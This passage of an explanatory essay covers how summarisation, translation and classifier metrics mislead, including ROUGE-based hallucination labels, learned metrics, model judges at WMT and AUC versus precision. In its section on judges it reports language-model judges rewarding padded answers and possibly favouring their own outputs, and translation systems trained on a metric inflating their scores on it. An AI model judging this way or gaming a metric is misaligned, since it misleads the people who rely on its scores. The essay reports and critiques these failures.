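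Low scores would matter less if every system lost the same amount, because their ranking would stay the same. Casola and colleagues tested this by ranking the systems 100 times, each time with randomly drawn references. With one reference per article, the ROUGE rankings from different draws had very weak to moderate correlations, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The exception was a set of extremely short summaries, for which all the metrics gave fairly stable rankings. Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per article, so a published ranking may depend on who wrote the reference.

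### Comparing scores across papers

A ROUGE score also depends on choices that papers often leave out. The software can report recall or F₁. It can average over references or take the best match, which would turn the 73% above into 100%. It can reduce words to their stems, so that "opened" matches "opening", and it can cut summaries off at a fixed length. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. Many also used software that calculated ROUGE incorrectly. A difference of one or two points between papers may therefore come from the software rather than the summaries.

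### Agreement with human ratings

The false date in the museum example might be an unlucky case, so we also need to compare ROUGE with ratings of real summaries. SummEval is a collection of news summaries that experts rated for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match the article. Casola and colleagues found weak or no correlation between ROUGE and all four ratings of single summaries. For consistency, though, ROUGE averaged over references did better than BERTScore, which compares words in a feature space.

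Those systems date from 2017 to 2019. The researchers also hired three master's students to rate nine newer summaries of each of 48 documents in 12 genres, four by language models and five by people. The correlations were lower than on SummEval, and extra references didn't help. The raters typically scored the models' summaries higher than the human ones. They picked Claude 3.5's summary as the best of the nine 17% of the time, compared with 9% for each human summary. When an output is better than the reference, a metric that rewards similarity to the reference will penalise some of the improvements.

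### People preferred GPT-3's summaries

Until 2022, researchers distrusted small ROUGE differences but generally thought that gaps of 5 points or more reflected human preferences. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, prompted only to summarise the article in a given number of sentences, with two models trained on standard summarisation datasets. These were BRIO, then the leading specialised system, and T0, which was also trained on many other tasks.

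Participants read summaries of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles and chose the best and worst summary of each article. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best, or tied for best, for 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO. For the BBC articles, the figures were 57% for GPT-3, 30% for T0 and 20% for BRIO. BRIO had higher ROUGE-L scores than GPT-3, however, with 31.4 against 24.7 on the CNN test set and 41.0 against 20.6 on XSum, a set of BBC articles.

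The researchers calculated ROUGE on the standard test sets, but collected votes on new articles because GPT-3 might have trained on the old ones. Tastes also varied, and all three voters chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. Even so, differences between the articles are unlikely to explain such large gaps in opposite directions.

A better explanation is that the specialised models had learned to imitate the references. T0 was trained on three of the datasets and outscored GPT-3 on those, but not on Newsroom, which was not part of its training.

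BRIO's results on BBC articles also show that a model can get a high ROUGE score and still generalise poorly. XSum uses each article's first sentence as the reference and removes it from the article. BRIO was trained on articles in this form and scored well on them. When Goyal and colleagues gave it complete articles, as any real user would, about 30% of its summaries were very poor. One read only "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced such failures with better attempts where they could, but voters still chose BRIO as the worst system for 56% of the articles. Adding one sentence at the top shifted the distribution enough to cause these failures, and the test set could not reveal them because all its articles lacked that sentence.

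### Marking short answers with ROUGE

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently. Researchers have built detectors that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, often from signs of the model's own uncertainty. To test a detector, they need a large set of answers labelled right or wrong. Many researchers labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F₁ against a short reference answer fell below a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5.

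This rule penalises complete sentences. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of *k* words contains it once, recall is 1 and precision is 1/*k*, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

With a cut-off of 0.3, every such answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 2/13, or 0.15, and fails. For a question about the length of a television season, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and would pass.

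### Hallucination detectors with better labels

The researchers behind that study asked what these labels had done to published results. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer thousands of questions from three datasets. They then scored the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their measure was AUC, which here shows how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries:

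| Detector | What it uses | AUC, ROUGE labels | AUC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | How much the network's internal states vary across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | How spread out those states are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
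| Answer length | The number of words or word pieces | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity looked strong with the ROUGE labels but did little better than guessing with the judge's labels. (The study reports a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.) The best of the four real detectors also changed, from eRank under ROUGE to semantic entropy under the judge, so a team that trusted the ROUGE labels would have chosen the wrong method to develop.

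Answer length explains much of this. ROUGE labelled long answers as wrong, so any detector whose score rose with length appeared to find errors. Length alone did better than every real detector under the ROUGE labels. Eigenscore's correlation with the length of Mistral's answers was 0.89, and eRank's was 0.80. The researchers also repeated sentences in the answers, which added no information. Four repetitions raised the AUC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open.

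The ROUGE labels were badly wrong. By ROUGE, 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers were correct, compared with 39.0% according to the judge. When the researchers added five examples of short answers to the prompt, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9% while the judge's fell to 35.8%. Accuracy as measured by ROUGE had nearly tripled, but the model had mainly learned to answer in the format of the references.

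The damage varied by model. For Llama, whose answers ROUGE labelled more accurately, the average AUC of perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed. AUC correctly measured how well detectors predicted the labels, but many of the labels reflected an answer's length rather than whether it was true.

The human evidence for the judge is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked 200 answers on which the judge and ROUGE conflicted, and three annotators agreed with the judge much more often than with ROUGE. This supports trusting the judge when the two conflict, but it doesn't show how often ROUGE is wrong overall. The paper also describes ROUGE's precision as high in one place and extremely low in another; its table gives 0.401.

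Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, avoided this selection problem by having a person label 900 answers to 300 randomly chosen questions. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well ROUGE-L agreed with those labels. Two people who labelled the same subset of answers agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The kappa between ROUGE-L and the human labels was 0.35 to 0.47, depending on which model wrote the answers, even with the cut-off tuned on other human-labelled answers.

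The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 to 0.5. With a one-word reference, a cut-off of 0.07 accepts any answer of up to 27 words that contains that word. This avoids rejecting long correct answers, but it also accepts answers that contain the right word and get something else wrong. At the tuned cut-offs, ROUGE-L missed nearly half the hallucinations. Tuning the cut-off can't fix the labels, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

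Model judges can make a similar mistake. When Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a prompt that led it to check answers against the reference alone, it marked true extra details as hallucinations. Its agreement with the human labels on Mistral's answers was 0.02. A prompt that told it to penalise only contradictions and false claims raised this to 0.62. The corrected AUCs in *The Illusion of Progress* are better estimates than the ROUGE figures, but they are not final because they also depend on the judge and prompt used.

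### Where ROUGE still helps

ROUGE is better at detecting missing content than false content. For example, the museum summary that left out the opening date had a recall of only 67%. One reference can't show whether an omission matters, since its writer may have included a minor detail. But if four people all mention the fire, a summary that leaves it out loses points against all four references. Casola and colleagues found that on SummEval, using more references generally improved agreement with human ratings. With more than three references, ROUGE-L averaged over the references also ranked systems more consistently than BERTScore did.

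A badly chosen cut-off can hide useful information in ROUGE scores. Across all the answers in the hallucination study, ROUGE was better than BERTScore at separating answers the judge marked right from those it marked wrong, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.77 for Llama and 0.83 against 0.73 for Mistral. A newer metric is therefore not necessarily better. Cost and habit also affect which metric researchers use. Kryściński and colleagues (2019) noted in *Neural Text Summarization* that none of the proposed alternatives had been adopted widely enough to replace ROUGE as the default.

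For systems trained on the same references, a large gap in ROUGE can still distinguish a very bad summariser from an adequate one. But Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular*, knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful summaries are, and described a master's project in which it predicted usefulness poorly. A developer who wants to know whether summaries help doctors, for example, would learn more by measuring how much doctors have to correct them.

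## Learned metrics and model judges: do they get past surface overlap?

BLEU and ROUGE give "medicine" no credit where the reference has "drug". The main response is to compare meanings, using a model that has learned from large amounts of text which words people use in similar ways. BERTScore does this with a general-purpose language network. COMET and MetricX also learn from human ratings of translations, and a model judge is simply asked to grade a translation. These methods work better than word overlap for some tasks but not for others.

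### BERTScore: matching words by similarity

BERTScore splits the reference and the output into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs both texts through a trained network. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. "Bank" therefore has one embedding next to "river" and another next to "loan". The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

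$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore matches each token of the reference *R* with the most similar token of the output *O*, and vice versa:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{o\in O}\cos(r,o)\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\max_{r\in R}\cos(r,o)$$

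It combines the two into F₁, as ROUGE does. Suppose the reference is "the drug is unsafe". One system writes "this medicine is dangerous", which is right, and another writes "the drug is safe". The similarities here are made up, but realistic enough to show the problem:

| Reference word | Best match in "this medicine is dangerous" | Best match in "the drug is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| the | this, 0.80 | the, 0.98 |
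| drug | medicine, 0.90 | drug, 0.97 |
| is | is, 0.95 | is, 0.95 |
| unsafe | dangerous, 0.85 | safe, 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.875 | 0.925 |

By plain word overlap, the correct sentence would score 1/4 and the wrong one 3/4. BERTScore gives them nearly equal scores, but the wrong sentence still scores higher. Opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" occur in much the same sentences, so a network that learns from context can easily give them similar embeddings. YiSi-1, a related metric, gives rare words more weight, which helps when the important word is rare.

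### COMET, MetricX and prompted judges

COMET learns from people which differences matter. It turns the source text, the translation and the reference into one list of numbers each, and a small network on top converts the three lists into a score. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average squared distance from human scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,t_i,r_i)-h_i\big)^2$$

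Here *s*, *t* and *r* are the source, translation and reference, *f* is the metric and *h* is the human score. If raters consistently gave low scores to translations that reversed the meaning, the network could learn to do the same. The 2022 version, COMET-22, was trained mainly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. CometKiwi is a related metric that works without a reference, and xCOMET also marks the words it classifies as errors.

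MetricX-25 does the same job with a much larger network, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its developers trained it on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, which came from two procedures. In one, raters scored each translation directly. In the other, called MQM, they marked each error, and the score was calculated by adding the penalties, usually −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. Each text given to MetricX-25 therefore has a label for the kind of score it should predict.

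A prompted judge needs no ratings. The organisers of the 2025 WMT contest gave 12 general-purpose language models the same instructions for scoring a translation, without worked examples or a reference translation.

### The 2025 WMT results

That contest compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems per pair. Lavie and colleagues deliberately made it hard by using a program to pick source texts that were likely to be difficult, choosing passages of several sentences, and including languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. Fourteen of the pairs had human reference translations.

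For whole systems, the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy. For single passages, they compared only translations of the same passage and counted how often the automatic rater agreed with a person about which was better, or that the two were equal. These are averages over the 14 pairs with references:

| Rater | What it uses | Systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
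| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, prompted to reason | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Fitted to ratings, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Fitted to ratings, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
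| Sentinel-cand | Control: translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Control: source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The strongest large language models were the best at ranking translation systems. Mistral 7B, a weaker model, scored 0.527 with the same prompt as GPT-4.1, only slightly above a control that never received the translation. On single passages, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three rank groups. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse there than Sentinel-cand, which can't detect mistranslations because it has nothing to compare the translation with.

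The two metrics fitted to human ratings did worse than BLEU in both columns. This counts against the view that learned metrics had made word-overlap metrics obsolete, and the organisers looked for explanations.

### Why the older metrics did so well

One candidate was the soft version of pairwise accuracy. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system results with the ordinary version, and hardly anything changed.

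Tuning had a larger effect, because some developers had used metrics such as COMET to train their translation systems, which inflated those systems' COMET scores. When the organisers kept only systems very unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, which stayed at 0.769. MetricX-25-Ref rose from 0.727 to 0.749.

The quality of the references also mattered. Human raters ranked the English–Russian reference only about tenth of 19 entries. The organisers compared three language pairs with poor references, including this one, with five that had very good references. On the pairs with poor references, accuracy at ranking systems was 0.14 to 0.16 lower for BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22 and 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1. Some weaker judges even did better on these pairs, probably because the pairs were easier for them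 in other ways. The advantage of the older metrics therefore depends on having a good human translation, which people checking a new text rarely have.

Two features of the test may also have favoured them, though the organisers tested neither. People rated only the half of the passages on which the systems' outputs differed most, as measured by chrF. The single-passage statistic may also penalise judges that give round scores. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so all its comparisons are ties, and it was right 19% of the time. A judge that gives 85 to most good translations would also produce ties and lose accuracy.

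In the contest, two systems had to differ by 3.0 points on BLEU, 0.017 on COMET-22 or 6.1 points on GPT-4.1's scale before there was an 80% chance that people would also find a significant difference between them. Yet a gap of 1.5 points on GPT-4.1's scale was usually enough to pass a significance test on its own scores. Passing that test shows that GPT-4.1 would probably score the same system higher on further passages, but not that people would prefer it.

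### The 2026 results

A year later the best model judges led on single passages as well. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the results for the eight language pairs to which the organisers gave priority:

| Rater | Systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
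| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

Both leaders worked without a reference translation. The Tencent team writes that every evaluator based on a language model clearly beat chrF, but gemba-poly did not. In the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the organisers' headline was that compact open models are competitive.

It is hard to say how much of the change since 2025 comes from better judges, because the single-passage statistic and the references also changed. The new statistic, designed by Dilanni and Deutsch, takes pairs of translations of the same passage and correlates the difference in their metric scores with the difference in their human scores. It takes account of how much better one translation is, and doesn't count exact ties. According to WMT (2026), the references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, so BERTScore and chrF were measuring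 closeness to text that was at least partly machine-made. Even so, chrF was only 0.034 behind the best judge at ranking systems.

Judges have also improved at locating errors. Automatic raters in the 2025 contest were far worse than people at marking which words were wrong, but *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports a judge that marks them as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. The researchers collected new expert annotations for English–Russian and tested their design choices on five other language directions.

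### The metric has to generalise too

A learned metric is a model with training data, so distribution shift affects it too. COMET-22's training data contains mistakes made by systems built before 2020, in the languages and types of text that WMT then covered. When it scores a 2026 system's translation of a video transcript into Thai, the system, language and type of text all differ from that data. BLEU has many faults, but it doesn't have this problem because it has no training data.

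Lavie and colleagues report that trained metrics do worse in domains they weren't trained on, and tend to score translations into a language according to how good such translations usually are. A good translation into a language with little data may get a low score because most earlier ones were bad. Other research teams contributed test sets to the 2025 contest that were designed to expose weaknesses, and these confirmed that the metrics agree poorly with human ratings for such languages. They also showed that the metrics, besides overrating fluent but irrelevant text as mentioned earlier, are unstable on very bad output and have a systematic gender bias. For example, a translator of the English "the doctor" may have to choose a masculine or feminine noun. If the source leaves the doctor's gender open, two translations that differ only in that choice should get the same score.

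In the 2025 contest, some systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters, an error that was rare in older test data. The organisers measured how well raters could pick out disastrous translations, those that a person had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F₁, with the best possible cut-off for each rater. People were much better than the machines mainly where this new kind of error occurred. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25-Ref 51% and COMET-22 42%. For Estonian, where the wrong script was not an issue, the second annotator reached only 24% and GPT-4.1 23%.

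Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, found the same weakness while building references for the 2026 contest. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and the researchers kept the translation of each document that scored best on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. It had mistaken Indonesian for Malay in nine of them, but the other 145 were real errors. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Deducting points for the wrong language solved the problem and worsened the average MetricX error score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 25, which means that the Russian text had scored about as well as the Kazakh text as a translation into Kazakh.

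The same researchers tested the metrics on 25,824 translations that people had rated in 2025:

| Metric | Pairwise accuracy on single passages | Correlation with ratings of the best translations |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 58.3% | 0.50 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 56.6% | 0.07 |
| xCOMET-XL | 55.9% | 0.17 |

Guessing would give about 50%. The last column covers only the translation that people had rated highest for each passage, where two of the three metrics were almost useless. On the full set of new candidates, the metrics' scores agreed closely with one another, but mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones.

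People don't do much better than 58% on close comparisons, which makes that figure less damning. In the *Hy-MT3* study, ten annotators scored translations, and experts derived a standard from those scores. On pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with that standard 54.7% of the time on average. The best annotator agreed with it 61.3% of the time, and the team's model judge 59.9%. The texts and languages were different, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 58%, but they suggest that no rater could get near 100%. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that different human rating procedures rank the same systems differently, so part of what looks like a metric's error may be uncertainty about the right answer.

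There is also evidence that learned metrics can generalise. In the Esperanto study described earlier, MetricX beat BLEU although its fine-tuning data contained no Esperanto. The underlying network had presumably learned something about the language, or its relatives, from ordinary text. The Ukrainian and Russian texts that passed for Belarusian show that such generalisation is unreliable, so anyone who uses a learned metric for a new language should first check it against a few hundred human ratings.

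### Judges that favour long answers or their own

Prompted judges avoid COMET's narrow training data but have biases of their own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 chatbot answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded answer higher 91.3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, but the size of the gap suggests that each new judge needs checking for length bias.

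The same study found that GPT-4 and Claude favoured their own answers more than human raters did, while GPT-3.5 did not. The researchers thought their data were too limited to establish a bias.

*Hy-MT3* gives a more recent hint of self-preference. Half of its main score comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge, and that model is also one of the translators. Under its own judgement, it came first among models that reasoned before answering, with an average of 94.1, two points ahead of the next. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The two judges had different instructions, and on the 2026 WMT texts alone GPT-OSS-120B scored DeepSeek within 0.05 points of the top. Among models that did not reason first, DeepSeek had no clear advantage even under its own judgement. A simple precaution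 is to use a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

### Reward models as metrics under another name

Scoring outputs is also a step in training. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the job metrics have always done, and that researchers in the two fields keep repeating each other's mistakes because they rarely read each other's work. Both groups have to deal with models that reward irrelevant features, and need good human ratings to check against.

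As evidence for the separation, Gehrmann counted citations in up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of the cited papers came from the other field. The count is rough because Gehrmann identified fields by words such as "metric" and "reward" in titles and abstracts, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

He also ran two small experiments to show what the fields could learn from each other. A benchmark for reward models included a set of difficult translation pairs, and its developers concluded from the results that the task needed more sophisticated methods. They had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi from 2022, which has 550 million parameters:

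| Correct choices (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The old metric was the best of the three for translation into Chinese and close to the best into German, but it was the worst into English. These results show that the benchmark should have included it, but not that dedicated metrics are better in general.

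The other experiment compared automatic judgements of whether a summary's claims come from the article with 7,793 human judgements. A dedicated metric's scores correlated with the human judgements at 0.59, and the best prompted language model's at 0.50. But the dedicated metric had trained on examples from the same collection, so its lead is evidence of local generalisation only. The experiment also gives a reason not to use one model judge to confirm another. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The two models probably relied on similar cues, so they could make the same mistakes.

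Gehrmann does not think metrics and reward models should merge. A metric usually measures one quality, such as accuracy, under a definition that other teams can share. A reward model has to cover many tasks as well as a particular company's policies, such as which requests its model should refuse. The COMET results of 2025 illustrate another reason to keep the two apart. Once developers have trained a system on a metric, a high score on that metric is poor evidence of quality. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. The same problem arises without training on the metric if a system generates several translations and uses the metric to choose one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that did this.

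## Precision and AUC: scoring classifiers

A classifier assigns cases to categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia. Its outputs are easier to check than translations because each test case has a label to compare them with. Most classifiers give each case a score, and users act on the cases that score above a threshold they choose. Precision and recall measure the decisions at one threshold, while AUC measures how well the scores rank the cases, regardless of the threshold.

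### Precision and recall

Suppose a classifier flags X-rays for a doctor to check. A flagged X-ray is a true positive (TP) if the patient has pneumonia and a false positive (FP) if not. An unflagged X-ray is a false negative (FN) if the patient has pneumonia and a true negative (TN) if not. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

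Precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick, and recall is the share of sick patients who are flagged. Medical papers call these positive predictive value and sensitivity. They also report specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. BLEU and ROUGE apply precision and recall to words.

Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that never flags anyone is 99% accurate, but its recall is zero. Recall alone is no better, since a program that flags everyone has 100% recall.

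### AUC for six patients

Suppose three patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold one patient at a time gives these results:

| Flag scores of at least | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
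| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3/6 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under it. Here the curve has a height of 1/3 for the first third of its width and 1 for the rest, so the area is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 7/9, or 0.78.

Comparing the patients in pairs gives the same number. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient with 0.9 outscores all three healthy patients, and the other two sick patients outscore two each, which makes 7 out of 9. AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

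$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

Here *i* runs over the *n*₊ positive cases, *j* runs over the *n*₋ negative ones, and *s* is the score. The calculation involves no judgement, so everyone who applies it to the same scores gets the same answer.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves their order, such as squaring them, leaves it the same. Dividing all six scores by 10 leaves the AUC at 7/9, although the average score is then about 5% in a group where half the patients are ill. AUC therefore does not measure whether a model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk turn out to be ill.

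Real models can rank patients fairly well despite very poor calibration. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A model trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.717 on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The slope of observed risk against predicted risk was 0.047, when it should be 1. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so the model greatly overestimated the risk at the NIH.

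### Base rates

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of 10,000 patients have the disease. The test flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Its precision is 90/1,080, or 8.3%. If half the patients had the disease, the same test would flag 4,500 sick and 500 healthy patients, for a precision of 90%. In general, with prevalence π,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

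The ROC curve is the same in both cases. Recall depends only on the sick patients and the false positive rate only on the healthy ones, so changing the proportions of the two groups affects neither. The curve may change if the patients within a group differ, for example if one clinic's patients have milder disease.

This stability helps researchers compare models across datasets, but a doctor who follows up the flags needs to know the precision. A model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH X-rays ranked patients better at the NIH (AUC 0.750) than at Mount Sinai (0.695). With thresholds that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases, its precision was only 1.5% at the NIH but 40.1% at Mount Sinai. Neither figure is impressive, because flagging every X-ray would have given a precision of about 1% at the NIH and more than a third at Mount Sinai.

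### Do different classifiers get different error costs?

Two classifiers with the same AUC can suit different uses. The classifier above ranked its six patients in the order sick, healthy, sick, sick, healthy, healthy. A second classifier that ranks them sick, sick, healthy, healthy, sick, healthy also has an AUC of 7/9. If missing a sick patient is five times as bad as a false alarm, the first classifier is better, because it finds all three sick patients with one false alarm, while the second raises two. If a false alarm is five times as bad as missing a sick patient, the second is better, because it finds two sick patients before its first false alarm, while the first finds only one.

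Researchers already knew about this problem when the statistician David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that there was a deeper one. If we know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, we can find the threshold that minimises the total loss from errors. If we don't know this ratio, we can average the minimum loss over many possible ratios, giving likelier ones more weight. Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that come from the classifier's own scores.

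For example, take two well-calibrated classifiers for a disease that half the patients have. One gives every patient a risk near 50%, and the other gives each patient a risk near 5% or 95%. A threshold of 50% is best when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a threshold of 5% is best when a miss is 19 times as bad. AUC weights each threshold by the number of patients who score near it, so it evaluates the first classifier mostly as if the two errors were equally bad, and the second mostly as if one were much worse than the other. But the harm of a missed diagnosis depends on the disease, not the classifier. Hand compared this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. He proposed an alternative, the H measure, which uses the same distribution of the errors' relative severity for every classifier.

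The argument assumes that users always choose the best threshold. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that this is too optimistic. Users may never have heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They supposed instead that the user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and that every balance between the two kinds of error is equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected cost is then

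$$\text{expected cost}=\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}+\frac14$$

Under these assumptions, a higher AUC always means a lower expected cost, and the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier. The extra 1/4 comes from badly chosen thresholds and remains even when the ranking is perfect. Flach and colleagues also pointed out that Hand's objection does not affect AUC as a measure of ranking.

Their reply shows that AUC can be a consistent average of costs, but not that this average matters in practice. It assumes that the threshold is set by picking a patient at random, which no hospital does. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing the threshold by a method that fits what is known about the costs, then comparing expected losses. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should compare classifiers at that ratio. AUC is more useful earlier,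 when nobody knows where or how people will use the model.

### Precision-recall curves for rare conditions

When positive cases are rare, a ROC curve can make a classifier look better than it is. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, attributed this to a natural misreading of specificity. In the example with 1% prevalence, a specificity of 90%, which sounds good, meant 990 false alarms for 90 correct flags. They recommended plotting precision against recall, which makes the false alarms visible.

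Many researchers have claimed that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better metric than AUC whenever positive cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues proved that the two areas differ mainly in how much weight they give to errors at the top of the ranking. Suppose a classifier ranks six patients in the order healthy, sick, sick, healthy, sick, healthy. The first and second patients are in the wrong order, as are the fourth and fifth. Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is the mean of the precision at each sick patient. The table shows the effect of swapping either pair.

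| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5/9 | 0.59 |
| Top pair corrected | 6/9 | 0.76 |
| Lower pair corrected | 6/9 | 0.64 |

Either correction raises AUC by 1/9, but the one at the top raises average precision more than three times as much as the other does. This emphasis on the top suits a drug company that can test only the most promising molecules, but not cancer screening, where the patients most likely to be missed have low scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for screening, though it gives those patients no extra weight either. The false positive rate at the recall the programme requires would be a more direct measure.

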